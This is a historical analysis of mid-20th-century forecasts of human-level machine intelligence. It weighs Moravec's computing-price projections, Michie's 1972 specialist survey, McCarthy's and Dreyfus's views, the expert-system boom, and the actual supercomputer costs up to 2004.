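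Even if every number was right, the calculation predicts only hardware as powerful as a brain. In the essay, Moravec wrote that machines able to think as well as people would begin to appear in ten years if software development "keeps pace". He expected them to cost about as much as a pocket calculator fifteen years after that, between 2001 and 2003. His forecast therefore depended on software, and in *The Endless Frontier* he admitted that the time needed to write the right programs was "a matter of controversy".

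Moravec defended it partly by comparing AI to the invention of the aeroplane. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, but inventors without a light and powerful engine found it "heartbreakingly difficult". With enough power even a shingle will fly, he wrote, and engineers learn aerodynamics best after some experience with bad aeroplanes. He thought AI researchers were trying to design the perfect aeroplane from first principles. In the memo, he blamed this partly on "scientific snobbery", saying that many leading researchers wanted to discover laws of intelligence and looked down on anyone who treated AI as an engineering problem of scale.

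The comparison fits Moravec's own work well. By the time it was retired in 1980, the Stanford cart could cross a large room in about five hours. It moved a metre at a time, and its computer worked for about fifteen minutes before each move. A computer a thousand times as fast would have planned each move in about a second, and Moravec could have tested hundreds of changes in the time he had needed to test one.

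Moravec's argument is less convincing where nobody has even a slow program that works. A powerful engine can lift a badly shaped plank, but a fast computer running a program without common sense only gets the wrong answer sooner. Moravec replied that "there are known brute force solutions to most AI problems", and that researchers lacked the power to run them. His argument depends heavily on that claim, but he named no such solution when he made it. McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, called the claim "simply false".

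Lighthill's combinatorial explosion is also a serious difficulty for Moravec's calculation. Because of it, a chess computer a million times as fast could look only about four moves further ahead. The objection is much weaker against his argument about eyesight, because the work of finding edges in a picture grows only in proportion to the number of points. Moravec had a good case that the early stages of vision needed more computing power, but he extended it to reasoning and common sense with much less support.

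Some recent readers think Moravec was right. Albanie (2025), in *Reflections on 2025*, praised the memo after spending months on specialised designs as a vision researcher at Oxford, only for a simple system trained with far more computing power to beat them in early 2021. This is evidence for Moravec's view of vision. But the winning system was trained, whereas Moravec in 1976 planned to write programs in extended versions of the programming languages Lisp and Algol, so researchers lacked more than computing power. In New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026), a blogger who quotes Albanie at length similarly objects that enough computing power is necessary but not sufficient.

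Moravec also expected faster computers to make programming easier. They could run better compilers, which turn a programmer's code into efficient instructions, and more powerful versions of tools such as Mathlab. These would help people build still better tools. The effect is plausible, but he did not estimate its size, so it cannot justify a particular date for machines matching human intelligence.

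Moravec's other main argument was that if intelligence evolved separately in molluscs, birds and mammals, it can't depend on a wildly improbable step. Octopuses and squid are clever, but their last common ancestor with humans lived about a billion years ago and was something like a hydra, with a primitive net of nerves. Moravec described a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl, probes the bowl and retreats several times, then grips the bowl and pulls at the cork. Crows can recognise up to seven objects without counting, while people manage three or four.

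This is a better argument than Jastrow's claim that evolution tends towards intelligence, because it doesn't require an overall trend. Moravec was also right to look beyond human beings. Any species that wonders about its origins must already be intelligent, however unlikely its evolution was, so the human case alone is weak evidence of how likely intelligence is to evolve.

But none of the separate examples reached human ability. Moravec wrote that no other species had developed a technological culture, so the last step may be the hard one. Evolution also took a billion years and vast numbers of animals. Moravec claimed that if nature has produced something, designing an equally good one "is not an impossibly difficult task". He may be right, but the task could still take centuries. Nature had also produced living cells, and nobody in 1978 could build one from scratch.

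Moravec did derive one date from evolution. In *The Endless Frontier*, he divided the history of the brain into three periods of about 300 million years each, from the first neurons to worms, from worms to "dumb vertebrates" and from those to people. He thought technology had gone through comparable stages in steps of thirty years, with electronic switching by 1920, electronic computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines" by 1980. The next step would bring "truly smart machines by 2010".

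The even spacing depends on which inventions he chose, and he counted the 1980 milestone two years early. The comparison also conflicts with his other work. A chart in the same text puts the PDP-10 at only about a hundredth of a bee's computing power, well below any vertebrate. Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991) still compared the best computer-controlled robots to the simpler invertebrates, so by his own ranking, machines had not reached the vertebrate stage eleven years after the date he gave for it. The 2010 date has much weaker support than his hardware dates, which at least started from a measured trend.

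### How Moravec's dates and estimates moved

Moravec later said that the first date had depended on a huge research programme. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalled that when he first wrote up the idea in 1974, he thought "an Apollo scale effort" costing a few billion dollars could link a million one-chip computers in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s it was clear that nobody would pay for this, so he assumed an effort on the scale of the American weapons laboratories and estimated about twenty years.

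The essay of 1976 to 1978 does not contain the Apollo condition. Moravec instead expected ordinary market prices to fall until the machine cost $1 million. He may have been remembering the 1974 draft, and the condition fits a remark in *The Endless Frontier* that the necessary power would be available "at great cost in a decade". (At his steady rate, a price of $100 billion would have fallen to $1 billion by 1988.) But readers of the essay could not see the condition, so it does little to excuse the forecast.

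In 1984 Moravec still thought that computers were a million times too slow, and he expected "human equivalence" in another twenty years, by 2004. In 1978 he had found that computing became a hundred times cheaper every decade, but he now wrote that it had improved by a factor of 1,000 every decade since the 1950s. At the earlier rate, the gap would have taken thirty years to close instead of twenty.

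Moravec raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain twice in the years that followed. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he calculated that matching the retina would take a billion operations per second and scaled this up by the number of neurons to ten trillion for the whole brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he scaled up by volume instead and reached a hundred trillion, or 100 million MIPS.

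| Year of text | Power needed (operations per second) | Price of the machine | Date for the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 to 1978 (essay) | 10^12 | $1 million | 1986 to 1988 |
| 1978 (*The Endless Frontier*) | 10^12 | $10 million | By the 21st century |
| 1984 | 10^12 | Not given | 2004 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million, then $1,000 | Before 2010, then by 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | About $1,000 | 2020s |

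Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to process images, the part he could check, hardly changed between 1976 and 1998. His PDP-10 timings from 1976 imply that one simple operation on ten images a second takes about 1,600 MIPS. In 1998 he estimated 1,000 MIPS for the retina, based on ten images a second, a million points per image and 100 instructions per point.

Almost all of the change in Moravec's estimate came from how he scaled up from the retina to the brain. He switched to scaling by volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by number of neurons would have led him back to 10^12. Scaling by volume made the estimate a hundred times larger, and nobody knew which method was right.

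Moravec tried to check his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had specialised chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make the two about equal. But he had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency, and if his estimate for the brain had been ten times higher, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have looked just as plausible.

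Moravec's forecast date slipped by about forty years between the essay and the 1998 paper, only partly because he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power. At a tenfold gain every five years, raising that estimate from 10^12 to 10^14 adds ten years. Lowering the price of the machine from $1 million to $1,000 adds fifteen, and no longer assuming a sudden collapse in prices adds five.

Most of the rest comes from the starting price. In the essay, Moravec thought $1,000 already bought nearly as much power as a PDP-10. In 1998 he wrote that one MIPS cost $1,000 in 1990, twelve to fourteen years later. (The comparison is a little unfair, because the first price covered only a processor and memory bought in bulk, while the second covered a complete personal computer.) Together these changes add 42 to 44 years to a date between 1986 and 1988, giving 2030.

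In 1978 Moravec considered a $10 million computer cheap enough for a humanlike machine. Twenty years later he thought such machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, because nobody would use a $10 million computer to imitate one person when it could be solving problems in physics.

He had also learned that researchers do not necessarily get more computing power when it becomes cheaper. General computer power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, he wrote, but AI programs ran at about one MIPS throughout because laboratories bought cheaper machines. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, traced the decline in prices from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later in that decade.

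Moravec had complained in the 1970s that AI researchers were using weaker computers than they had to, so he didn't invent this explanation after his forecast failed, convenient as it was. The economist Robin Hanson questioned the reasoning in an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998). He asked whether, if progress depends on the power of the typical researcher's computer, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else. Progress surely also depends on the number of people trying out ideas, in which case buying many cheap machines was not simply a waste. Moravec had partly conceded this in 1984, when he wrote that the computing power spent on convenience and spread among more users was "a good investment".

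In the same exchange, Moravec wrote that the unconscious part of human intelligence needs "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", meaning trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of memory. His price curves had never shown how a machine would acquire that knowledge, but his later dates left more time for it. In the essay, the hardware and the thinking machine arrive together, but in *The Endless Frontier* they are about ten years apart. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots with computers of 100 trillion instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, at least twenty years after he thought such computers would be cheap.

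## What surveys and specialists said at the time

Good, Jastrow, Sinclair and Moravec all volunteered their forecasts, and people who do so may expect human-level machine intelligence sooner than their colleagues do. Muehlhauser found only one survey of specialists from before 2005. Donald Michie, who studied machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, reported its results in the *Nature* article *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973).

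### Michie's 1972 survey

In 1972, sixty-seven computer scientists from Britain and the United States, working on machine intelligence or in related fields, answered a survey. They estimated how many years it would take to get a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". This is close to what human-level machine intelligence usually means, although each respondent had to decide what "adult human level" required.

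Michie printed the answers only as a graph. Muehlhauser took the percentages from a more readable version in a 1973 conference paper by Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*.

| Answer | Date implied | Share of respondents | Right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | By 1992 | 27% | Wrong |
| 20 to 50 years | 1992 to 2022 | 32% | Wrong |
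| More than 50 years | After 2022 | 42% | Right |

At the end of 2022, no machine could do the full range of an adult's intellectual work, so the respondents who had answered fifty years or less, about 58% of the total, were wrong. (The rounded percentages add up to 101.) The other 42%, who had said only that it would take more than fifty years, were right.

Grace (2015) wrote in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of the survey's predictions had not yet been shown wrong. The twenty-year deadline had passed by then, but the fifty-year deadline had not. It passed in 2022, so systems built since then cannot make the fifty-year predictions correct.

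Between 27% and 58% of the specialists surveyed expected human-level machine intelligence by 2000, which was 28 years away. The share was about 35% if the dates expected by those who answered "20 to 50 years" were spread evenly over that period. Good's claim that a far more capable machine would more likely than not arrive within the century was probably a minority view, but a large minority held something like it.

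The figures from Michie's 1972 survey are imprecise because, Grace thinks, respondents had only five answers to choose from. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, they split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. Someone who expected human-level machine intelligence in 2007 would have had to round to 1992 or 2022. Grace gives the median answer as 50 years, later than the 30 to 40 years typical of surveys since, but adds that many people may have meant 35 and rounded up. If the estimates of those who chose 50 years were evenly spread, the median was about 42 years, and the specialists of 1972 were about as optimistic as those of the early 2000s.

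Little is known about how the survey was done. AI Impacts could not establish whether Michie ran it himself. He didn't report how many people refused to answer, and nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. Grace counts sixty-three respondents rather than sixty-seven, perhaps because four skipped this question. Michie wrote that an objective basis for such predictions was "lacking at present" and that he could only record samples of opinion.

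Even so, the survey is much better evidence of what specialists thought than the printed forecasts are. As a reader commented under Grace's post, the respondents had not selected themselves, whereas people who expect human-level machines soon talk about them more and get more press attention. The result also fits what Lighthill reported in the same year, that most people working on general problem-solving programs did not expect a general learning system in the twentieth century.

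Specialists who doubted the date did not necessarily dismiss the idea. Of those who answered a question about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half called it "negligible". Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

### Forecasts of particular products

Firschein and his three co-authors, who worked at Lockheed's research laboratory in Palo Alto and at the Stanford Research Institute, also ran their own study. It probably grew out of a plan by the San Francisco Bay Area chapters of three professional societies. A newsletter for AI researchers, now in the Computer History Museum's online archive (2016), described the plan.

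Firschein and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and can then revise their own. They asked when prototypes and commercial versions of various hypothetical products would appear. The products included robot tutors, household robots, computer psychiatry and self-driving cars, according to *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, a blog post by the law firm Aird & Berlis.

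In a later article for IEEE Spectrum (1974), the same four researchers expected prototypes of computer-controlled artificial hearts, livers and lungs in the mid-1980s, which was far too early, at least for livers. Their hardware forecast was more modest. According to Aird & Berlis, they expected a cheap single-chip computer running at 20 MIPS by 1998. That is as fast as twenty PDP-10s, but only a fifty-thousandth of the speed that Moravec would soon estimate for the brain.

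The surveyors acknowledged weaknesses in their method. The three rounds took each expert about five hours in total, and some who disliked the approach answered half-heartedly. The experts also had to rate their own expertise. True experts tended to underrate themselves and novices to overrate themselves, so most people ended up as "moderately expert" and the best-informed answers got too little weight.

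The same researchers did not think these products would amount to human-level machine intelligence. In the conference paper, they called machines "still remote" from anything comparable in complexity to human thought. One reason, they wrote in IEEE Spectrum, was that a programmer could choose a good way to represent a problem, but no program could find one. Another was that a theorem-proving program slowed down with every fact it was given, because it could not filter out the irrelevant ones. They added that programs designed to be very general usually performed unacceptably badly.

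### McCarthy's range of five to 500 years

In June 1972, ten men met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, with the support of the Rockefeller Foundation, to discuss threats to humanity from machines with intelligence comparable to that of humans. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* (2023), a history of such concerns in the 1970s, lists Michie and McCarthy among them, along with Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a Bank of Scotland director from outside the field.

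In a letter from Stanford University dated 21 April 1972, McCarthy told Michie that it was probably possible to write programs more intelligent than people in every way. But he said nobody knew how long this would take, because "some fundamental discoveries have yet to be made", and most likely nobody had even identified the fundamental problems. He wrote that it might need a stroke of genius like Newton's or Einstein's, and might take five years or five hundred.

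McCarthy gave a journalist the same range five years later, so by then he had held the view for some time, and it was not just a joke for the press. The letter also makes it a little more plausible that Minsky shared this view around 1970, as he later recalled, although the first record of him quoting it is from 1981.

A forecast of five to 500 years can hardly fail, so McCarthy deserves little credit for not having been proved wrong. The forecast does have some content, though. If each doubling of the time is equally likely to include the arrival date, the middle of the range is 50 years (ten times five and a tenth of 500), or 2022, the same as Grace's median for the survey. The chance of arrival by 2000 is about 37%, close to the survey's 35%. McCarthy gave no probabilities, so this is only one way to read him, but on this reading he was less willing than his colleagues to name a decade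 and no more pessimistic.

McCarthy's reason for the range is more useful than the range itself, because if the missing part is a discovery, nobody can predict its date by extending a curve of computer prices, as Moravec tried to do. McCarthy thought hardware would matter after the discovery. He told Michie that a machine equal to a person would become much more intelligent "with just the next generation computer", so he expected people and machines to be equals only briefly. Good also expected rapid progress after the first such machine.

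Others were more pessimistic about the near future. Creative Computing's *Primer on Artificial Intelligence* (1977) contrasted Simon's twenty-year forecast with the view of P. E. Greenwood, who saw little progress since about 1960 and thought the prospects "not bright". It added that both sides had many supporters.

### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known critic of the optimists. He attacked the field in 1965 in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and expanded the report into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972.

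Dreyfus argued that AI researchers misunderstood thinking. Their programs applied explicit rules to separate facts. He thought people usually notice what matters in a situation without checking everything else, and can cope with ambiguity. A programmer who tried to write rules for what matters would need more rules for when to apply them, and so on without end.

AI researchers had met the same difficulty in their own work. Michie borrowed an example from Terry Winograd, who had written a program that could discuss a small imaginary world in English. In the example, city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they feared violence", or because "they advocated revolution". A reader sees at once that "they" means the councilmen in the first case and the women in the second. Michie wrote that a program would need knowledge of almost every part of social and political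 life to do the same.

Michie also thought that going down to the tobacconist would be much harder for a machine than flying to the Moon. The computer on board the Apollo spacecraft did not need to plan, because programmers had written a routine for every probable situation. On the way to the tobacconist, the stairs might be blocked, the front door locked or the weather wet, and nobody could write a routine for everything that might happen.

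Dreyfus also denied that success on small, tidy problems showed progress towards solving the hard problem he had pointed to. He compared such claims to climbing a tree and reporting progress towards the moon. In a 1982 article that Muehlhauser quotes, a Fortune journalist called this mistake the "first-step fallacy" and defined it as assuming that success with a simple system is the first step to a practical, intelligent machine.

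In his forecasts, Simon expected methods for proving theorems to work for all other kinds of thinking. But in a textbook proof, someone has already stated the relevant facts, so a program can succeed without being able to pick them out in everyday life.

Later judgements of Dreyfus differ. Muehlhauser found that some histories of AI describe him as badly misinformed and others as largely right but rude. Muehlhauser had expected to agree with the first group, but after reading the 1965 report he concluded that its criticisms of 1960s methods were mostly correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He also found that AI researchers had hardly answered the report, and had often misrepresented it when they did. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call Dreyfus's work "very prescient". They write that the insiders at the 1956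 Dartmouth College conference, where AI got its name, should have made far more reliable predictions than an outside philosopher, but that the opposite happened.

Muehlhauser admits that both assessments have the benefit of hindsight. He is not sure he would have found the report convincing in 1965, or would even have read a philosopher's attack on famous computer scientists.

Dreyfus's criticism of hand-written rules has held up well. Programmers never found rules that could work out in general what a pronoun like Winograd's "they" refers to. Language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, now do this routinely, and nobody had to write out the knowledge the models use.

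Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer". If he meant that computers could never do it, his claims have held up badly, because neural networks run on digital computers. Muehlhauser defends him by citing other passages in the 1965 report which make clear that he meant computers programmed with the methods of the time. That is a fair reading of the report, but the title of Dreyfus's book *What Computers Can't Do* made this qualification easy to miss.

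The first-step fallacy is a real mistake, but knowing about it doesn't help much in predicting which first steps will lead to better systems. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published proofs that simple neural networks could not do certain things. Funding for neural networks soon fell to almost nothing, according to a textbook history that Muehlhauser cites. Yet those networks were early steps towards the systems that now work. Funders made the opposite mistake to Simon's by treating the limits of a simple system as the limits of everything that might be developed from it.

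Dreyfus's argument is therefore a good reason to reject Simon's dates, but it does not offer better dates. It is also weaker against Moravec, who did not base his dates on what existing programs could do.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, came closer than either of them to describing what eventually worked. At a panel discussion in 1961, he said that engineers would almost certainly have much smaller components within a decade, but that nobody knew the brain's circuitry well enough to copy it. He suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, in which no single part had a simple function and which worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". This describes a neural network fairly well, although today's networks are programs, not a separate type of computer. Shannon gave no date and warned that people might find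 such a machine very difficult to invent.

### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation project

In the 1970s many researchers gave up on general programs and turned to narrow ones. Danny Hillis, who later designed computers, remembered that the AI laboratory at MIT was in "explosive growth" when he visited as a first-year student in 1974. By the time he joined it a few years later, the methods that had worked in simple demonstrations did not seem to work on larger problems.

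Expert systems avoided this difficulty by using specialist knowledge to narrow the search. One of the first was Heuristic DENDRAL, the chemistry program that Lighthill had singled out. It worked out a compound's structure from its mass spectrum, a measurement of the fragments its molecules break into. The program kept one list of pieces the structure had to contain and another of pieces it could not contain, and it rejected any candidate that lacked a required piece or included a forbidden one.

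Michie reported that the formula of di-n-decyl ether allows 11,428,365 different structures, which DENDRAL reduced to 22,366 using its chemical rules and the mass spectrum. When the chemists added a measurement of the number of methyl groups in the molecule, only one candidate remained. Michie wrote that the program now outperformed postdoctoral chemists on certain classes of compounds. But its rules were useful only in chemistry.

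Companies began to make money from expert systems around 1980. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called R1 to work out which parts each customer's computer order needed, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 in use by 1988 and 500 more in development. According to the textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

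In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The United States responded with a research consortium, and Britain restored much of the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report. The Japanese project ended in the early 1990s. Its engineers had built working prototypes of computers that ran many steps of logical reasoning in parallel, but these had little commercial success, partly because ordinary computers improved so quickly. None of the prototypes could converse or reason like a person. Sinclair had treated the project as a reason for optimism in 1984, so its failure removed one reason for his forecast, but it did not affect his estimate of when engineers could match the brain's complexity.

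Many AI researchers were uneasy about the boom while it was still growing. In 1982 Patrick Winston of MIT worried that a fad would create "romantic expectations" and then great disappointment, as had happened before. Two years later Minsky and Roger Schank, another leading researcher, told Fortune that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques, which had become practical as computing got cheaper. They thought real advances in machine intelligence still needed breakthroughs in programming. Their remark gives Moravec some support, since cheaper computing had turned old ideas into useful products, though it had not made those products any more general.

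In 1984 senior researchers held a panel discussion on the danger of another collapse. The moderator, Drew McDermott, described "deep unease" among researchers with more than about four years in the field. They feared that expectations were too high and would lead to an "AI winter", a term that seems to come from this panel. McDermott urged researchers to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public. They failed, and by the end of the decade the market for expert systems had fallen sharply.

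### What the boom of the 1980s had promised

Muehlhauser concludes that the enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mainly about profitable, narrow products, not human-level machine intelligence. The historian Daniel Crevier likewise recalled that broad artificial intelligence still seemed many years off, while programs that captured an expert's decisions in one subject seemed close. The few dated forecasts in Muehlhauser's collection are consistent with this, since Moravec and Waltz both relied on trends in computer power, not the success of expert systems.

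*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (Rosenberg, 1988) discussed the field's social effects through four applications: expert systems, image processing, robotics and programs that understand ordinary language.

There is some evidence on the other side. The 1982 Fortune article opened by asking whether researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough towards "genuine intelligence", which it ranked with the Industrial Revolution. Muehlhauser dismisses this as a hook, because the rest of the article described how hard it was to make even simple programs work. He is probably right about the journalist's own opinion, but a magazine would hardly have chosen that hook if its readers had no interest in thinking machines. Time's essay *The Mind in the Machine*, from the same period, described the fear that machines would overtake people as more urgent now that computers had artificial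 intelligence.

Sinclair's 1984 forecast is stronger evidence against Muehlhauser, who does not discuss it. Sinclair cited the Fifth Generation project and the spread of expert systems, and predicted that machines would surpass people. So at least one prominent businessman had connected the products with human-level machine intelligence. The Japanese government had also encouraged the connection by promising "intelligent" computers.

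Muehlhauser's conclusion still seems right for the specialists and for the companies that funded the boom. DuPont bought programs to save money, and the researchers whom journalists asked about general intelligence mostly said it was far away. The conclusion is less certain for the public, because nobody surveyed them and the magazines printed both stories at once.

Anyone using this history to judge later forecasts should therefore not count the collapse of the expert-system market as a second failed prediction of human-level machine intelligence. Investors lost money because narrow programs were expensive to maintain and less useful than their sellers had claimed. That is a good reason to distrust sales forecasts for AI products, but only weak evidence about Moravec's dates, which did not depend on expert systems.

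## Computer hardware by 2000 compared with the forecasts

Moravec's dates depended on the price of computing, which is fairly easy to check because laboratories recorded the speed and cost of their computers. In the 1970s he estimated the brain's computing power at a million PDP-10s, or a trillion (10^12) operations per second. In his essay he expected a machine that powerful to cost $1 million by 1986–1988, and in *The Endless Frontier* he expected one to cost $10 million by the start of the new century.

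### What the fastest computers cost

Moravec counted instructions, but supercomputer makers usually count floating-point operations, which are arithmetic steps on numbers with a decimal point. There is no fixed conversion rate between the two. On the Cray-1A, a supercomputer of 1977, one instruction could add as many as 64 pairs of numbers, whereas a small computer without special arithmetic circuits needs many instructions for a single floating-point addition. In 2004 Moravec compared a machine's floating-point speed directly with his estimates for the brain. The difference in units matters little when a computer is a thousand times too slow, but it makes a shortfall of two or three times hard to judge.

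Peak speed is how fast a computer could run if no part of it ever had to wait. TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers, instead ranks machines by their measured speed on the Linpack test, in which they solve a large set of equations.

The National Center for Atmospheric Research paid $8.86 million for its Cray-1A, according to NCAR's *CRI Cray-1A S/N 3*. Twelve years later, a laboratory in Ohio installed a $22 million Cray that was briefly thought to be the fastest computer in the world, according to the Ohio Supercomputer Center's *Cray Y-MP8/864*. Its peak speed was 2.7 billion calculations a second. A similar machine reached 2.14 billion on the Linpack benchmark, according to TOP500's *Y-MP8/8256*.

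In December 1996, a computer that Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories to simulate nuclear weapons became the first to pass a trillion operations per second. The machine, later known as ASCI Red, reached 1.06 trillion on the Linpack benchmark, nearly three times the previous record, according to Intel's *One Trillion-Operations-Per-Second!* (1996). It used 7,264 processors, about three-quarters of the number planned. The contract was worth $55 million according to Sandia's *Sandia Putting Expertise in Advanced Software Applications into Teraflops Supercomputer*, but $46 million according to Route Fifty's *DOE picks Intel to Build teraflops machine* (1995).

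The American government paid $110 million for a later weapons computer, ASCI White (Chartier, *IBM hits power milestone*, 2000). It took first place on the TOP500 list in November 2000 with 4.9 trillion operations per second (TOP500, *No. 1 system from November 2000 to November 2001*). Japan's Earth Simulator then held first place for five lists in a row (R&D World), which means until June 2004. The Register (2003) gave its speed as 35.9 trillion operations per second.

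Moravec's example of a cheap supercomputer was a cluster of 1,100 Apple desktop computers at Virginia Tech, which he dated to 2004 and said cost about $6 million. It was already third on the TOP500 list of November 2003, at 10.28 trillion operations per second. R&D World's *Virginia Tech Builds 10 TeraFlop Computer* (2003) gives the cost as $5.2 million, and The Vindicator's *Super bargain* gives it as about $7 million, compared with at least $250 million for the Earth Simulator.

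| Year | Machine | Operations per second | Price | Price per trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Cray-1A | 160 million (peak) | $8.86 million | $55 billion |
| 1989 | Cray Y-MP | 2.7 billion (peak) | $22 million | $8 billion |
| 1996 to 1997 | ASCI Red | 1.07 trillion | $46 to $55 million | $43 to $51 million |
| 2000 | ASCI White | 4.9 trillion | $110 million | $22 million |
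| 2002 to 2004 | Earth Simulator | 35.9 trillion | At least $250 million | At least $7 million |
| 2003 | Virginia Tech cluster | 10.28 trillion | $5.2 to $7 million | $0.5 to $0.7 million |

From the Cray-1A to the Virginia Tech cluster, the price of a given amount of computing fell about 100,000-fold in twenty-six years. That is close to tenfold every five years, the rate Moravec had assumed. (None of these prices allows for inflation, which would make the fall a little steeper.)

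But the decline was uneven. The price fell only about sevenfold in the twelve years between the two Crays, then more than 150-fold in the next seven and a half. Cray had designed its processors specially for supercomputers, while ASCI Red used thousands of Pentium Pros, which were also used in office workstations. In 1989, supercomputers were more than ten times as expensive as the trend in Moravec's forecast implied.

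### Ordinary computers

The figures for ordinary computers come mainly from Moravec himself. The VAX is a useful starting point because its first model, introduced in October 1977, became the standard for measuring MIPS (Compute!, 1992).

| Period | Typical computer | Speed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | PDP-10 | 1 MIPS | About $500,000 when new |
| Early 1980s | VAX | 1 MIPS | $100,000 |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | 1 MIPS | $10,000 |
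| 1990 | Cheap personal computer | 1 MIPS | $1,000 |
| 1997 | Personal computer | Over 100 MIPS | A few thousand dollars |
| 2000 | Computer for AI research | 1,000 MIPS | A few thousand dollars |

The figure for 2000 is from *AI's Sudden Boil*. Moravec (2003) wrote in *Robots, After All* that personal computers with 1,000 MIPS were common by 2003.

Moravec had an interest in showing steady progress, but an independent series gives a growth rate very close to his. In *The Progress of Computing*, the economist Nordhaus (2001) found that computer performance grew by an average of 55% a year between 1940 and 2001, or tenfold every 5.3 years.

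### Moravec's price forecasts

The forecast that a machine capable of a trillion operations per second would cost $1 million by 1986 to 1988 was fifteen to seventeen years too early. In 1989 that much computing power still cost about $8 billion on the fastest computers, and its price fell below $1 million only in 2003, with the Virginia Tech cluster. The forecast relied on a sudden collapse in prices and started from too low a price.

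Moravec's forecast of a $10 million machine by the new century came close. At ASCI White's measured speed, a trillion operations per second cost $22 million in 2000. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *asci white partnership celebrated* gives the machine's peak speed as 12.3 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the price per trillion was about $9 million, and the forecast was correct. The Earth Simulator may have reached the target on measured speed in 2002, though its known price is only a minimum. Moravec was therefore either right or two to three years early, depending on whether peak or measured speed is used.

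Some of this was luck, because two errors partly cancelled out. Moravec started from a price of $100 billion for a trillion operations per second, when the Cray-1A's price already worked out to $55 billion. He then predicted that prices would fall 10,000-fold, but they fell only about 2,500-fold between the Cray-1A and ASCI White.

Moravec made two other forecasts in the same text, and both failed. He expected enough power for a brain to be available by 1988, at great cost. A billion dollars would have bought forty-five of the $22 million Crays in 1989, but together they would have had only an eighth of the power he thought necessary. ASCI Red arrived eight years after his date. He also thought special-purpose circuits might bring the price down to a year's salary within twenty years, but even the Virginia Tech cluster cost at least half a million dollars for a trillion operations per second.

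Moravec did better on design. In the essay he proposed linking huge numbers of cheap, mass-produced processors, and engineers built ASCI Red and the Virginia Tech cluster in roughly that way, though with thousands of processors rather than a million. Neither machine used the superconducting switches that he and Jastrow had anticipated.

Memory grew too. In the essay, Moravec suggested a trillion bits of bulk storage for a machine equivalent to a human nervous system. ASCI White had six trillion bytes of memory, or 48 trillion bits.

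AI researchers did not get these supercomputers. In 2000 an AI program typically had 1,000 MIPS, a thousandth of what Moravec had thought necessary in the 1970s. He later argued that supercomputers would have been pointless for robotics, his own field, because a robot's computer could at best replace a human driver worth perhaps $10 an hour, while supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour. That is a good reason not to run a finished robot on a supercomputer, but a weaker reason not to use one for research, where a single successful experiment could be worth far more than an hour's driving.

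The weapons laboratories, whose level of effort Moravec had assumed in his twenty-year estimate, got the power on time and used it for weapons.

### Jastrow's growth rate

If the gap between computers and the brain was a millionfold, as Moravec thought, computers needed six tenfold gains to close it:

- At tenfold every five years, Moravec's rate, this takes 6 × 5 = 30 years from 1978, which gives 2008.
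- At tenfold every eight years, the rate in Jastrow's essay, it takes 6 × 8 = 48 years, which gives 2026.
- At tenfold every seven years, the rate in his interview, it takes 6 × 7 = 42 years, which gives 2020.

None of these dates is in the 1990s, so Jastrow's own rates do not support his forecast if the gap was a million.

However, Moravec tracked the price of a given amount of computing, while Jastrow tracked the power of computers, which can increase just because somebody pays more for a machine. ASCI White was about 30,000 times as fast as the Cray-1A, but it cost twelve times as much. Moravec's millionfold gap also started from the PDP-10, a medium-sized machine by 1978. The gap between the fastest computers and his estimate of the brain was closer to 10,000-fold.

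Jastrow's rate was much too low for the fastest computers. At his rate of tenfold every eight years, their speed would have increased about 750-fold between 1977 and 2000, but the actual increase was forty times greater. His forecast implied a gap of a factor of about 400, which would have closed when a computer reached 64 billion operations per second. The record was already 368 billion before ASCI Red broke it in 1996.

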